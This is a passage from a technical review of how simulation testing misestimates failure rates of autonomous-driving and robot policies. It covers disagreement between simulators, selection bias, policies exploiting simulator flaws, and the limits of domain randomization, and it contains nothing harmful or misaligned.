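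| Total | 7 of 29 | 5 of 29 | 7 of 23 | 7 of 29 |

In total, 17% of the fully simulated runs failed, compared with 24% of the real ones. The simulated car failed only on a course where the real car never did, and the real car failed only on courses where the simulated one never did. The totals were close because the simulator's false alarms happened to be about as common as the real failures it missed, so the totals alone could make the simulator seem fairly accurate.

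The samples are small, but chance is not a good explanation for all three mismatches. If the real and simulated failure rates were equal, a split as extreme as five failures against none would happen about 0.4% of the time. The corresponding figures are 4% for the modular system's four against none and 5% for the new room.

Comparing the four set-ups helps locate the causes. The simulated car handled differently from the real one, and its left turns had a 45% smaller radius. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removes this error by using a real car, but the end-to-end system still failed all five runs on the hard course. It failed none with real images, so the simulated images were the likely cause. On a standard similarity score, where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

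The team tested the modular system more directly by giving its planner the correct obstacle positions instead of letting the system find them. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, so its four failures without those positions came from detecting the obstacles too late or badly. In simulation the system did not have this problem, with or without the correct positions.

Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row. But it needs a real car in a real room, so nobody could use it for a million runs. The inserted obstacles are also simulated, so a real object that the sensors cannot see, such as the lorry with reflective film, would be missing unless somebody modelled it. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a small car on two simple tracks, and their simulator was not fully photorealistic. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial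 simulators and full-size cars.

### When two simulators disagree

Developers without a track can still compare one simulator with another. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They kept the scene simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations, and produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. The team counted a scenario as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect them.

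The totals were again almost the same, with 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. The team then ran each set in the other simulator. Only 78 of the 229 unsafe PreScan scenarios were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, and 38 of the 171 safe ones became unsafe. When the Pro-SiVIC set was run in PreScan, 212 of the 236 unsafe scenarios stayed unsafe and all 164 safe ones stayed safe.

The simulators therefore disagreed on 47% of the scenarios found with PreScan and 6% of those found with Pro-SiVIC. The rate depends on which simulator the tests come from, so neither number measures how similar the simulators are in general. A search for failures in one simulator tends to find scenarios that fail because of that simulator's peculiarities, and many of these failures do not occur elsewhere.

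Some of the differences had nothing to do with the physics of driving. The pedestrian in PreScan was a man who swung his arms, and the one in Pro-SiVIC was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. The system also lost about 20% of Pro-SiVIC's messages because it could not process them fast enough, although the team repeated each run 20 times to limit the effect. In both simulators, though, the system failed to detect the pedestrian in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues argue that if a system's performance doesn't carry over to a second simulator, it would be overly optimistic to expect it to carry over to the real world.

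### What agreement can show

A developer could respond by counting only the failures that happen in both simulators. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, do this for lane-keeping systems. They group test roads by number of bends and sharpest curve, estimate each group's chance of failure in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and multiply the two estimates. They then check how well the product predicts where the same system fails in the digital twin of a 1:16 scale car.

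The tests covered three systems, each trained once on simulated images and once on images altered to look real. In four of the six comparisons, the product correlated better with the twin's failures than either simulator alone, while a single simulator did better in the other two. Correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, so even the combination left much of the variation unexplained.

The twin is itself a simulator. Biagiola and colleagues justify using it by citing earlier evidence that steering angles in the twin and on the physical car are statistically indistinguishable. But Stocco and colleagues found that a car of this kind and its twin followed different paths even though their steering angles matched in the same way, so agreement with the twin is weak evidence about the physical car.

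The product is conservative about reporting failures, as they say, but for a safety claim it errs toward understating the risk. If a group of roads has a 10% chance of failure in each simulator and in reality, the product is 1%. A high product can still help engineers find the roads where failures are most likely, but it is not an estimate of the failure rate.

Borg and colleagues' results show how much the rule matters. Of the 400 scenarios found with PreScan, 78 were unsafe in both simulators and 267 in at least one. A developer could avoid investigating false alarms by working only on the 78, but a cautious estimate of risk would have to start from the 267, which still leaves out failures that neither simulator can produce.

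Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, search for failures in two simulators at once and use a third to check them. A failure counts as valid if the system also fails all five runs in the third simulator. Across three lane-keeping systems, 70% of the failures found this way were valid, compared with 65% for Biagiola and colleagues' method and 47% for a search in one simulator.

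The simulator pairs differed widely, which the averages don't show. For one system, 99% of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey were valid. Donkey was the digital twin in the earlier study. For another system, only about 25% of the failures found with that pair were valid, compared with 80% for BeamNG and Udacity. A developer who doesn't already know which pair suits a system could easily choose the wrong one.

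The 99% also depends on the use of Udacity to check the failures. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that Udacity's car steers less well than the cars in the other two simulators, and suggest that this could explain why Udacity seemed more reliable for checking failures than for finding them. A car that steers badly will leave its lane on many difficult roads, so it will also fail on most roads where failures were found in other simulators, whether or not those failures would happen in reality.

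Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which roads would give different results in different simulators, so that the search could skip them. For the first system, these roads lay between the ones that clearly passed and the ones that clearly failed. Skipping them raised the average number of valid failures for all three systems. But a small error in the simulator could change the outcome on these roads, so a developer who wants to know the real failure rate would have good reason to test them on a track.

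None of these checks involves a test that passed. Sorokin and colleagues rerun only failures, so their validity rate measures false alarms but not false confidence. In his lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) likewise limits the benefit of agreement to the validity of "detected failures". Agreement on a failure is good evidence that the cause isn't a quirk of one simulator, so the failure is worth investigating.

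When simulators agree that a system passes, the evidence is much weaker, because simulators often leave out the same things. Sorokin and colleagues gave their three simulators the same asphalt road, green grass and sunny weather so that the tests would be comparable. A system that loses the lane markings in heavy rain would pass in all three.

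## Policies tested in the simulator that trained them

Developers often train a policy in the same simulator that they later use to measure its failure rate. Training searches for the policy with the best simulated score, which favours policies whose simulated scores are too high. The resulting policy will therefore usually look safer in the simulator than it is.

Part of this excess is luck, because the simulator happened to draw situations and settings that suited the policy. Fresh runs in the same simulator will reveal this part. The rest comes from errors in the simulator's physics, which those runs will reproduce.

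### Why the best score is too high

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the part that comes from luck. They train robot controllers with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical or visual settings at random from run to run. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the score of policy $\theta$ under settings $\xi$, such as masses and friction coefficients, and let $J(\theta)$ be its average over all possible settings. Nobody can train on all of them, so the optimizer maximizes the average over $n$ sampled settings:

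$$\hat J_n(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,\xi_i).$$

For a policy fixed in advance, this average is correct in expectation. The best score in the sample can't be lower than that policy's score in the same sample, so the expected best score is at least $J(\theta)$. This holds for every policy, including the one with the highest true average, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_\theta J(\theta).$$

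The simulation optimization bias is the average amount by which the best score found in simulation exceeds the best true score. Likewise, for a failure rate, where lower is better, the lowest rate found in simulation is too low on average. The winning policy's simulated score exceeds its own true score by, on average, at least as much as the bias, because its true score can't be higher than the best true score.

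Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult that has a 70% chance of being on Venus and a 30% chance of being on Mars. The person can only choose how far to extend the spring, and wants to fly as low as possible on average. The flight height is zero with an extension of 1.5 m on Venus or 0.5 m on Mars. With the paper's values for gravity and spring stiffness, the best compromise is about 1.25 m, which gives an average height of 30.1 m.

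If the person simulates only one randomly drawn planet, the optimizer finds the perfect extension for that planet and the simulated height is zero. The true average height is then about 64 m, because the catapult may be on the other planet. With 30 simulated planets, most of the luck averages out, and the bias shrinks to 0.91 m, meaning the best simulated height is on average that far below 30.1 m. The chosen extension is still slightly wrong, which adds about 0.9 m to the true height, so the simulation understates the height by about 1.8 m. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias never grows as the number of sampled settings increases.

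### Choosing the best of many policies

The same luck affects a developer who tests several finished policies and keeps the one with the lowest upper confidence bound. Suppose 100 policies each fail an average of 4.6 times per million simulated runs. Any particular policy has a 1% chance of completing a million runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 64%. The developer would choose that policy and report a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per million, which is below its true rate in simulation.

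Vincent and colleagues prove that if each of $m$ bounds holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, the lowest of them holds with probability at least $(1-\delta)^m$. For 100 policies and 95% bounds, this is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The probability can really be that low if all the policies are equally good, because the lowest bound is then valid only if all 100 are. If the policies' results are so far apart that luck can't change their order, the lowest bound still holds 95% of the time. A developer can't count on that, so the remedy is to make each bound stricter from the start, with an error of only

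$$\bar\delta=1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

For 100 policies, $\bar\delta$ is 0.051% instead of 5%. The bound after $n$ runs without a failure rises from $3/n$ to $7.6/n$, so the developer in the example would report 7.6 per million, which is above the simulated rate of 4.6. The bound grows slowly with the number of policies, reaching $12.2/n$ for 10,000. If the developer tests all the policies on the same simulated situations, the results are no longer independent, and the slightly stricter $\bar\delta=\delta/m$ applies.

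Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They compared 20 plans, ran each 30 times and kept the plan with the lowest 80% bound on its cost. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bounds held at least 80% of the time and the uncorrected ones did not.

Instead of correcting for the number of candidates, the developer can choose a policy first and then test it on fresh runs. The ordinary bound of $3/n$ then applies, because luck in the first set of runs has no effect on the second. This is the practical choice after training by trial and error, which compares too many policies to count. But if the policy does badly and the developer tries another, each attempt counts as a candidate again.

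### A stopping rule and two real machines

Muratore and colleagues use the bias to decide when to stop training. They train a candidate policy on a few sampled settings, starting with five. They then train 20 reference policies, each starting from the candidate and using its own newly sampled settings. They compare the candidate with each reference policy in the settings that reference policy trained on. The reference policies have an advantage there, so the average difference in score should overestimate how far the candidate is from the best possible policy. If a 95% upper confidence bound on this difference is below a threshold, they stop training. Otherwise, they sample more settings and start again.

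The thresholds were 50 points for one machine and 60 for the other, and the final bounds were 46 and 55. A policy earns at most one point per time step, and simulated runs lasted up to 2,000 steps for the first machine and 2,500 for the second. Training the reference policies takes most of the computation, and none of them is deployed on the robot.

The rule limits how much better another policy could do, but not how often the trained policy fails. If every possible policy fails in 1% of settings, the trained policy can match the best one and still fail that often. The rule also covers only new settings drawn from the same distribution as the training settings, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that a real machine lies within that distribution.

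They tested their policies on two real machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 runs of 4 seconds on the Ball-Balancer and 10 runs of 8 seconds on the Cart-Pole. For comparison, they also trained policies in a simulator with one fixed group of settings. These policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the Ball-Balancer runs and in every Cart-Pole run.

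The policies trained on randomized settings succeeded in most cases. This is evidence for randomization more than for the stopping rule, because policies from an older randomization method without the rule also transferred. On the Cart-Pole, all the policies had a larger gap between simulation and reality. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause was a worn plastic gear wheel. The simulator did not model the wear, so sampling more settings would not have revealed the problem.

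### Policies that exploit errors in the simulator

Suppose a simulator gives the correct failure rate, 100 per million runs, for 999 of 1,000 policies. The remaining policy exploits a flaw in the simulated physics and never fails in simulation, but fails in 1% of real runs. Averaged over all the policies, the simulated rate is only 10 per million too low. But the optimizer will choose the policy that exploits the flaw, whose simulated rate is 10,000 per million too low, and a billion new simulated runs would still show no failures.

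*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* makes the same point about simulators learned from data. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step that a policy learns to reach repeatedly. The paper therefore proposes training simulators to minimize the largest gap between simulated and real scores over all the policies of interest, instead of the average prediction error. A discrepancy term must likewise cover the policy that the optimizer picked, which is likely to have an unusually large gap.

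In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) measured this effect with a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a given point in a room. They trained nine navigation policies in the Habitat simulator, with different sensors and simulator settings. They then set up three layouts of cardboard obstacles in a real room and copied each layout into the simulator from 3D scans. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times in reality and three times in simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took about 40 hours. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal.

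In simulation, all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, while the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Policies had learned to cut corners by sliding. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if the line passed through a wall, so some simulated paths were shorter than the shortest possible real one.

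To measure how well the simulator predicted differences between policies, Kadian and colleagues calculated a sim-vs-real correlation. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all the policies, the correlation is

$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

The correlation coefficient between simulated and real scores is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and close to 0 if there is no such trend. It was 0.18 for the success rate and 0.603 for a score from 0 to 1 that also rewards short paths. On the second score, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies had the opposite order in reality.

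The team then tried 22 versions of the simulator, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best version, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and only five pairs of policies still changed order. Averaging the published path scores shows which policies had gained most from the flaw.

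| Policies | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| All nine | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

With sliding on, the simulator overestimated the performance of the policies trained with sliding by 0.16 and of the others by 0.08. Training with this flaw seems to have roughly doubled the overestimate, although the two groups also trained with different amounts of random movement error.

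The correlation of 0.844 is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 simulators using the same real runs on which they reported its correlation. Even without this selection, a 95% confidence interval based on only nine policies would run from about 0.4 to 0.97. Testing the chosen simulator with new policies or in a different room would be fairer.

Even a correlation of 1 would only show that the simulator ranks these policies correctly, because every simulated failure rate could still be too low by the same factor.

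### Recent cases

Researchers still run into such exploits. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a real version of the four-legged Ant that Vincent and colleagues had used in simulation. In early experiments, policies earned high simulated scores by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, which moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one. The team changed the softness and damping of the simulated contacts until fast motor commands no longer made the robot slide.

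They also trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked about ten with simulated speeds between 13 and 23 cm/s, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All of them walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation was sixth fastest on the real robot, about where a policy picked at random would finish on average. Some of the change in ranking may be due to chance, since each policy had only one real test and the robot sometimes got tangled in its cables.

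In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained policies to make a humanoid robot jump, first by copying a reference jump and then by jumping higher. They trained one policy in a standard simulator and another in a simulator with a correction for the robot's motors, learned from 6.5 minutes of real walking. After the first stage, both policies worked on the real robot. After the second, the policy from the standard simulator failed on landing, while the policy from the corrected simulator jumped higher and landed stably. Fey and colleagues call this "consistent with" the standard-simulator policy exploiting errors in the motor model. Extra randomization of the robot's properties during that policy's training did not prevent the failure.

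*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, describes a policy that learned to command a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. This policy was never run on the fish, so nobody knows how badly the fish would have swum. The study instead let the policy control only a few gait parameters, which kept its motions close to those used to fit the simulator. This makes errors in the simulator harder to exploit, but it also rules out any good policy that needs other motions.

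Policies can also fail outside their training simulator when that simulator is a neural network. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained such simulators on recordings of a four-legged robot, trained walking policies inside them, and then tested the policies in a conventional physics simulator that stood in for reality. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in this test. The recordings cover 200 seconds of walking with no falls, so the network that predicts falls had no examples of them to learn from.

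Singh had far less data than the developers of the original system, and more data might have helped. But better predictions alone did not reliably produce better policies. Singh also adapted the original developers' simulator to the test physics in 18 different ways. All 18 versions predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed.

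### Testing in a second simulator

Testing a policy in a simulator that was not used to train it can reveal some of these exploits. Tests in CARLA, for example, revealed that Sisask and colleagues' policy drove round the stop line.

Robotics teams often test a policy in a second simulator before trying it on hardware. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes policies trained to walk in the IsaacGym simulator, then tested in another simulator, MuJoCo, with softer ground, rougher terrain and modified feet, and finally on a real humanoid. The tracking figures in *AGILE* (2026), a set of methods for training humanoid robots, also come from a second simulator. The team had no motion-capture system to measure the real robots, so they only checked that the robots stayed stable and completed their tasks. Such figures measure how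 well a policy transfers between simulators, and the real failure rate could still be very different.

Testing in many other simulators would not have exposed the sliding exploit. Kadian and colleagues note that sliding along walls was also the default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and common in several others. A second simulator also loses its value as a test if developers keep adjusting a policy until it passes there, because they are then optimizing it for both.

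### Using real trials

Real trials can expose flaws that all the available simulators share, but they are slow. Kadian and colleagues tested each of their nine policies in 45 real runs. If a policy never failed in 45 runs, we could conclude only that its failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. If the developer also used those runs to choose the best of the nine policies, correcting for that choice would raise the limit to about 11%. The developer would need fewer runs overall if they used a few to choose a policy and then tested only that policy in new runs.

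Developers can also use real data to correct the simulator, as Fey and colleagues did. This works only if the robot already performs well enough to produce useful data. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports an attempt with Digit, a humanoid robot whose policy could not make it walk backwards. The recordings therefore contained no valid backward walking, and the team could not find simulator changes that reproduced the falls.

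Results from real trials also apply only to the version of the policy that developers tested. If they keep training it in the simulator, it may learn to exploit a simulator error that the tested version didn't. In the jumping experiment, real trials after the first stage would have found nothing wrong with the policy, though it later failed on landing.

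## Does randomizing the simulator cover reality?

A policy can learn to exploit a simulator error that is the same in every training run. Many developers therefore use domain randomization. Nobody knows the exact friction, mass, motor delay, lighting and texture a robot will meet, so the simulator draws new values from wide ranges for each run. The argument is that if the ranges are wide enough, reality is one more combination of these values, and a policy that can handle every combination will also handle reality.

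The argument goes back to *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation* (2017), in which Tobin, Fong and colleagues hypothesized that with enough variety in training, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Experiments support this hypothesis, but they also show that a policy can fail more often in reality than it does over the randomized settings, so developers can't treat its simulated failure rate as an upper bound.

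### What randomized training achieves

Tobin and colleagues trained neural networks to locate simple objects on a table, using only simulated images with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions. The networks' error was about 1.5 cm on average on 480 real webcam images, compared with only 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Their accuracy on real images was still good enough for a robot to pick up objects.

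Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI then tried the method on a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), they trained policies to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds to reach a target or completed 50 rotations. The policy trained with all the randomizations completed a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, compared with 2 for a policy trained without the physical randomizations and 0 for one trained without any. The team alternated between the policies on the same hand, so wear is unlikely to explain the difference. Learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomization and 3 years without it.

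In simulation, the same policy completed a median of 50 rotations, and fewer than half of its 100 trials ended in a failure, so it failed on at most about 1% of rotations. On the real hand it failed 9 times in 197 attempted rotations, or 4.6%, which is at least four times the simulated rate.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) used an algorithm to set the ranges instead of choosing them manually. The algorithm starts from one simulated setting that matches measurements of the real hand. It repeatedly fixes one parameter at the edge of its range and tests the policy there, then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. The table shows results on the block task, with 10 real trials per policy. The simulated trials used the manually chosen ranges from 2018.

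| Policy | Average rotations in simulation (maximum 50) | Average rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| 2018 policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The new policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 rotations in fresh simulations drawn from its training ranges, but 2.7 on the real hand. In simulation it did slightly better than the policy trained for the same time with automatic ranges, but on the real hand that policy did about five times as well.

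The hand-chosen ranges had worked in 2018, when the team tuned them by going back and forth between the simulator and the robot, so that success depended partly on real trials. The team had since modified the hand without retuning the ranges. The old policy's drop from 18.8 to 4.0 rotations also shows how much the real failure rate can change when the hardware does.

Randomization can make results worse in simulation but better in reality. One of the team's neural networks estimated the orientation of the Rubik's cube from camera images. Without randomization, its error was 4.0° in simulation and 128.8° in reality. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

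The best policy for the Rubik's cube trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In 10 real trials on a cube with built-in sensors, it completed half of a standard scramble 6 times and the whole scramble twice. With only 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the whole-scramble success rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

### The average over settings

Let $f(\xi)$ be the policy's failure rate when the simulator's settings are $\xi$. A developer who tests the policy on randomized settings usually reports the average of $f(\xi)$. Markov's inequality limits how many settings can be much worse than the average:

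$$\Pr\big(f(\xi)\ge a\big)\le\frac{\mathbb E[f(\xi)]}{a}.$$

If a policy's average failure rate across simulator settings is 1 in 10,000, at most 1% of those settings can have a failure rate of 1 in 100 or more, because any more would push the average above 1 in 10,000. But the real robot's conditions may match one of the settings in that 1%. The same average also allows a policy that always fails in one setting out of 10,000, and if that setting matches reality, the policy fails in every real run.

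The average would be the right figure if real conditions changed between runs in the same way as the simulator's settings. Some do, such as the position of an object on a table, but a robot keeps the same motors and often the same floor. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends redrawing each parameter as often as it really varies. Akkaya and colleagues' final training ranges included gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², although gravity in the laboratory is always about 9.8. Training on such a wide range can make a policy more robust, but an average over that range doesn't estimate the failure rate under the gravity found on Earth.

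OpenAI's real hand was also unusual compared with the simulated ones. In simulation, the new policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 7.5 rotations short of 50. By Markov's inequality, at most $7.5/49$, or 15%, of the simulated trials ended with one rotation or none, whereas at least half of the trials on the real hand did. The real hand either resembled one of the worst simulated hands or lay outside the ranges, and we can't tell which from the scores.

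### The worst case over the range

If real conditions are within the simulator's ranges, the worst failure rate over all the settings is an upper bound on the real rate, but it can be much higher than the average. Suppose a simulator draws the friction between a walking robot's feet and the floor evenly from 0.3 to 1.6, the range that *Pro-HOI* (2026) uses to train a humanoid robot. It also draws the robot's load and motor delay independently. The failure rates below are invented, and the robot falls only under the conditions shown.

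| Conditions in which the robot falls | Share of simulated runs | Falls per million runs in these conditions | Average falls per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction below 0.4 | 7.7% | 1,300 | 100 |
| Friction below 0.4 and load in the top tenth | 0.77% | 13,000 | 100 |
| Friction below 0.4, and load and delay both in the top tenth | 0.077% | 130,000 | 100 |

The average is 100 in every row, but the worst case rises from 13 times the average to 1,300 times. In the last row, a heavily loaded robot with slow motors on a polished floor would fall in 13% of its runs.

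Random testing easily misses such combinations. In the last row, 1,000 random draws have a 46% chance of containing none of the bad settings. Testing 300 random settings without finding a bad one shows only that at most about 1% of settings are bad, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The developer would also need about 30,000 clean runs in each setting to show that the failure rate there is below 1 in 10,000. That is nine million runs, and correcting for testing 300 settings at once would add more. A fast simulator can do that many, but the real robot's conditions may still match one of the bad settings that the tests missed.

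Training also tends to favour policies that do well on average, and the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) gives average performance as the goal of training. Suppose policy A fails 100 times per million runs in every setting, while policy B fails 10,000 times per million in 0.5% of settings and never in the rest. B averages 50 failures per million, so training for the lowest average failure rate would choose B, although its failure rate in the worst settings is 100 times A's.

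Developers can train for the worst case instead, but the policies may be too cautious to be useful. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that even ordinary randomization can make policies too cautious if the ranges are too broad.

The ratio-type bound can lie between the average and the worst case. If the real conditions are spread evenly over a tenth of one range, the largest ratio is 10, so the real failure rate is at most 10 times the average. If this holds independently for $k$ parameters, the factor is $10^k$. With an average of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 10% for three parameters and 100% for four. Andrychowicz and colleagues randomized seven kinds of physical parameter. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real conditions, but they weaken this bound because a smaller share of the simulated runs falls near those conditions.

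### Effects without a setting

Even the worst case over the randomized range covers only what the simulator can produce. Tobin and colleagues listed effects that physics simulators of the time left out, including bending parts, play in the gears, wear and fluid motion.

Andrychowicz and colleagues added several effects that their robot hand simulator lacked, including delays, play in the motors and moments when the tracking system lost sight of a marker. A policy trained without these additions completed a median of 2 rotations on the real hand, the same as one trained without physical randomization. So the randomization worked much better because engineers had thought of these effects and written code for them.

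The simulator still left out some physical effects. The real hand pulls its fingers with tendons and has soft surfaces, while the simulated one applied force directly to the joints and used rigid contacts. Sometimes the edge of an object got caught in a screw hole that did not exist in the simulator. The hand could turn a ball only a few times in a row. The team thought this might be because they had not randomized anything related to rolling, or because a ball is more sensitive to details like the screw holes.

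*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* expresses this limit mathematically. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect on a robot as adding joint torques that depend on the robot's state. The simulator's formulas determine which added torques are possible, and the envelope argument works only if the difference between the simulator and the real robot matches one of them. Many simulators use motor models too simple to reproduce friction that changes with speed, or a motor's tendency to stick at certain angles. Some don't allow contact softness to be changed during training.

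The study therefore adds torque from a small neural network with new random weights in each training run. Policies trained this way were more robust than those trained with ordinary randomization, both in simulation and on a real humanoid. The networks can produce many more kinds of error than the simulator's own parameters, but the team still has to choose how large the errors can be. Extra torques at the joints also do not cover a camera or lidar that fails to detect an obstacle, like the lorry with reflective film in world B.

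### Settings drawn independently

Akkaya and colleagues' algorithm draws each parameter independently from its own range, but real conditions often depend on each other. *Physical AI* gives the example of a material's appearance and its friction.

Suppose snow reduces both tyre grip and visibility, and both are poor in the same 5% of real runs. A simulator that draws them independently, each poor 5% of the time, makes both poor in only 0.25% of runs. If a car fails only when both are poor, the simulated failure rate is too low by a factor of 20, even though the simulator gets the range and frequency of each one right.

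Independent draws can also produce impossible combinations. Static friction is a surface's grip before it starts to slip, and dynamic friction, its grip while sliding, cannot be higher. According to *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the standard method in the Isaac Lab simulator draws the two independently, then lowers the dynamic value to the static one if it is higher. *Pro-HOI* gives ranges of 0.3 to 1.6 for static friction and 0.3 to 1.2 for dynamic. With these ranges, the simulator would have to correct about 35% of the draws, and in those a foot would lose no grip when it starts to slip. The bicycle paper changes the method to spread the draws more evenly over the possible combinations.

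### Ranges chosen by judgement

The ranges are often only loosely based on measurements. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) trains a humanoid to walk, and *Pro-HOI* trains one to handle objects. Both use the same ranges for static friction, dynamic friction, bounciness and the position of the torso's centre of mass. Both teams probably adopted conventional ranges, since separate measurements would be unlikely to match exactly.

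Conventional ranges can work well for training, where a real test soon shows whether the policy transfers. To support a bound, however, they must contain the real conditions, and *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* notes that nothing guarantees this. Automatic ranges don't solve the problem, because the algorithm stops widening a range when the policy starts to perform poorly at its edge. The final width therefore depends on what the policy can handle, and the real conditions may still fall outside the range.

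### What theory proves about transfer

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that randomized training can work without any real data. They model the simulator as a set of $M$ possible worlds, one of which is the real one, and assume that training finds the policy with the highest average score across all $M$. They bound the policy's loss, which is how far its score in the real world falls short of the best possible score there.

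The main step resembles the proof of Markov's inequality. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ points in each of the $M$ worlds. The trained policy has the best average score, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Losses can't be negative, so its loss in any single world, including the real one, is at most $MC$. For a continuous range of settings, the bound divides $C$ by the probability of drawing a setting close to reality and adds a small term for the remaining difference.

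A policy with memory can lose little in every world because it can work out which world it is in and adapt. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Its 2018 policy completed a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, while a version without memory completed 3.5. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory was enough to predict correctly, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

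Chen and colleagues' bound for a finite set of worlds is of the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss grows more slowly than the length of the run, so the loss per step becomes very small in long enough runs. For short runs the bound is useless. With 10 worlds and 300 steps, the formula gives about $1{,}500D$ points before any constant factor, while the most a policy can lose is 300.

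The theorem also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other. That is reasonable for a robot arm that can always return to its starting position, but a car can't undo a collision. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. A driving policy may crash while finding out how slippery the road is. In simulated tests, the Rubik's cube policy also failed much more often early in a trial, before it had adapted.

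Like the stopping rule of Muratore and colleagues, the theorem only compares the trained policy with the best possible one, so it doesn't bound the failure rate even if all its assumptions hold.

Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound safety directly. They add up a cost for unsafe behaviour over a run and prove that

$$\text{real cost}\le\text{average simulated cost}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\overline W.$$

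Here $\overline W$ is the average distance between the simulator's next-state predictions and the real outcomes, $L$ limits how fast the expected future cost changes with the state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The last term is another discrepancy term, equal to $99\,L\,\overline W$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Calculating it exactly requires data from the real system.

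The team replaced this term with one they could compute in simulation. At each step they predicted the next state under several randomized settings and added a penalty to the cost if the predictions disagreed. They then tested policies in five real trials each on a small race car and ten each on a four-legged robot. Policies from ordinary randomized training met the cost limit in simulation but clearly broke it on both real machines. Policies trained with the penalty stayed within the limit on both.

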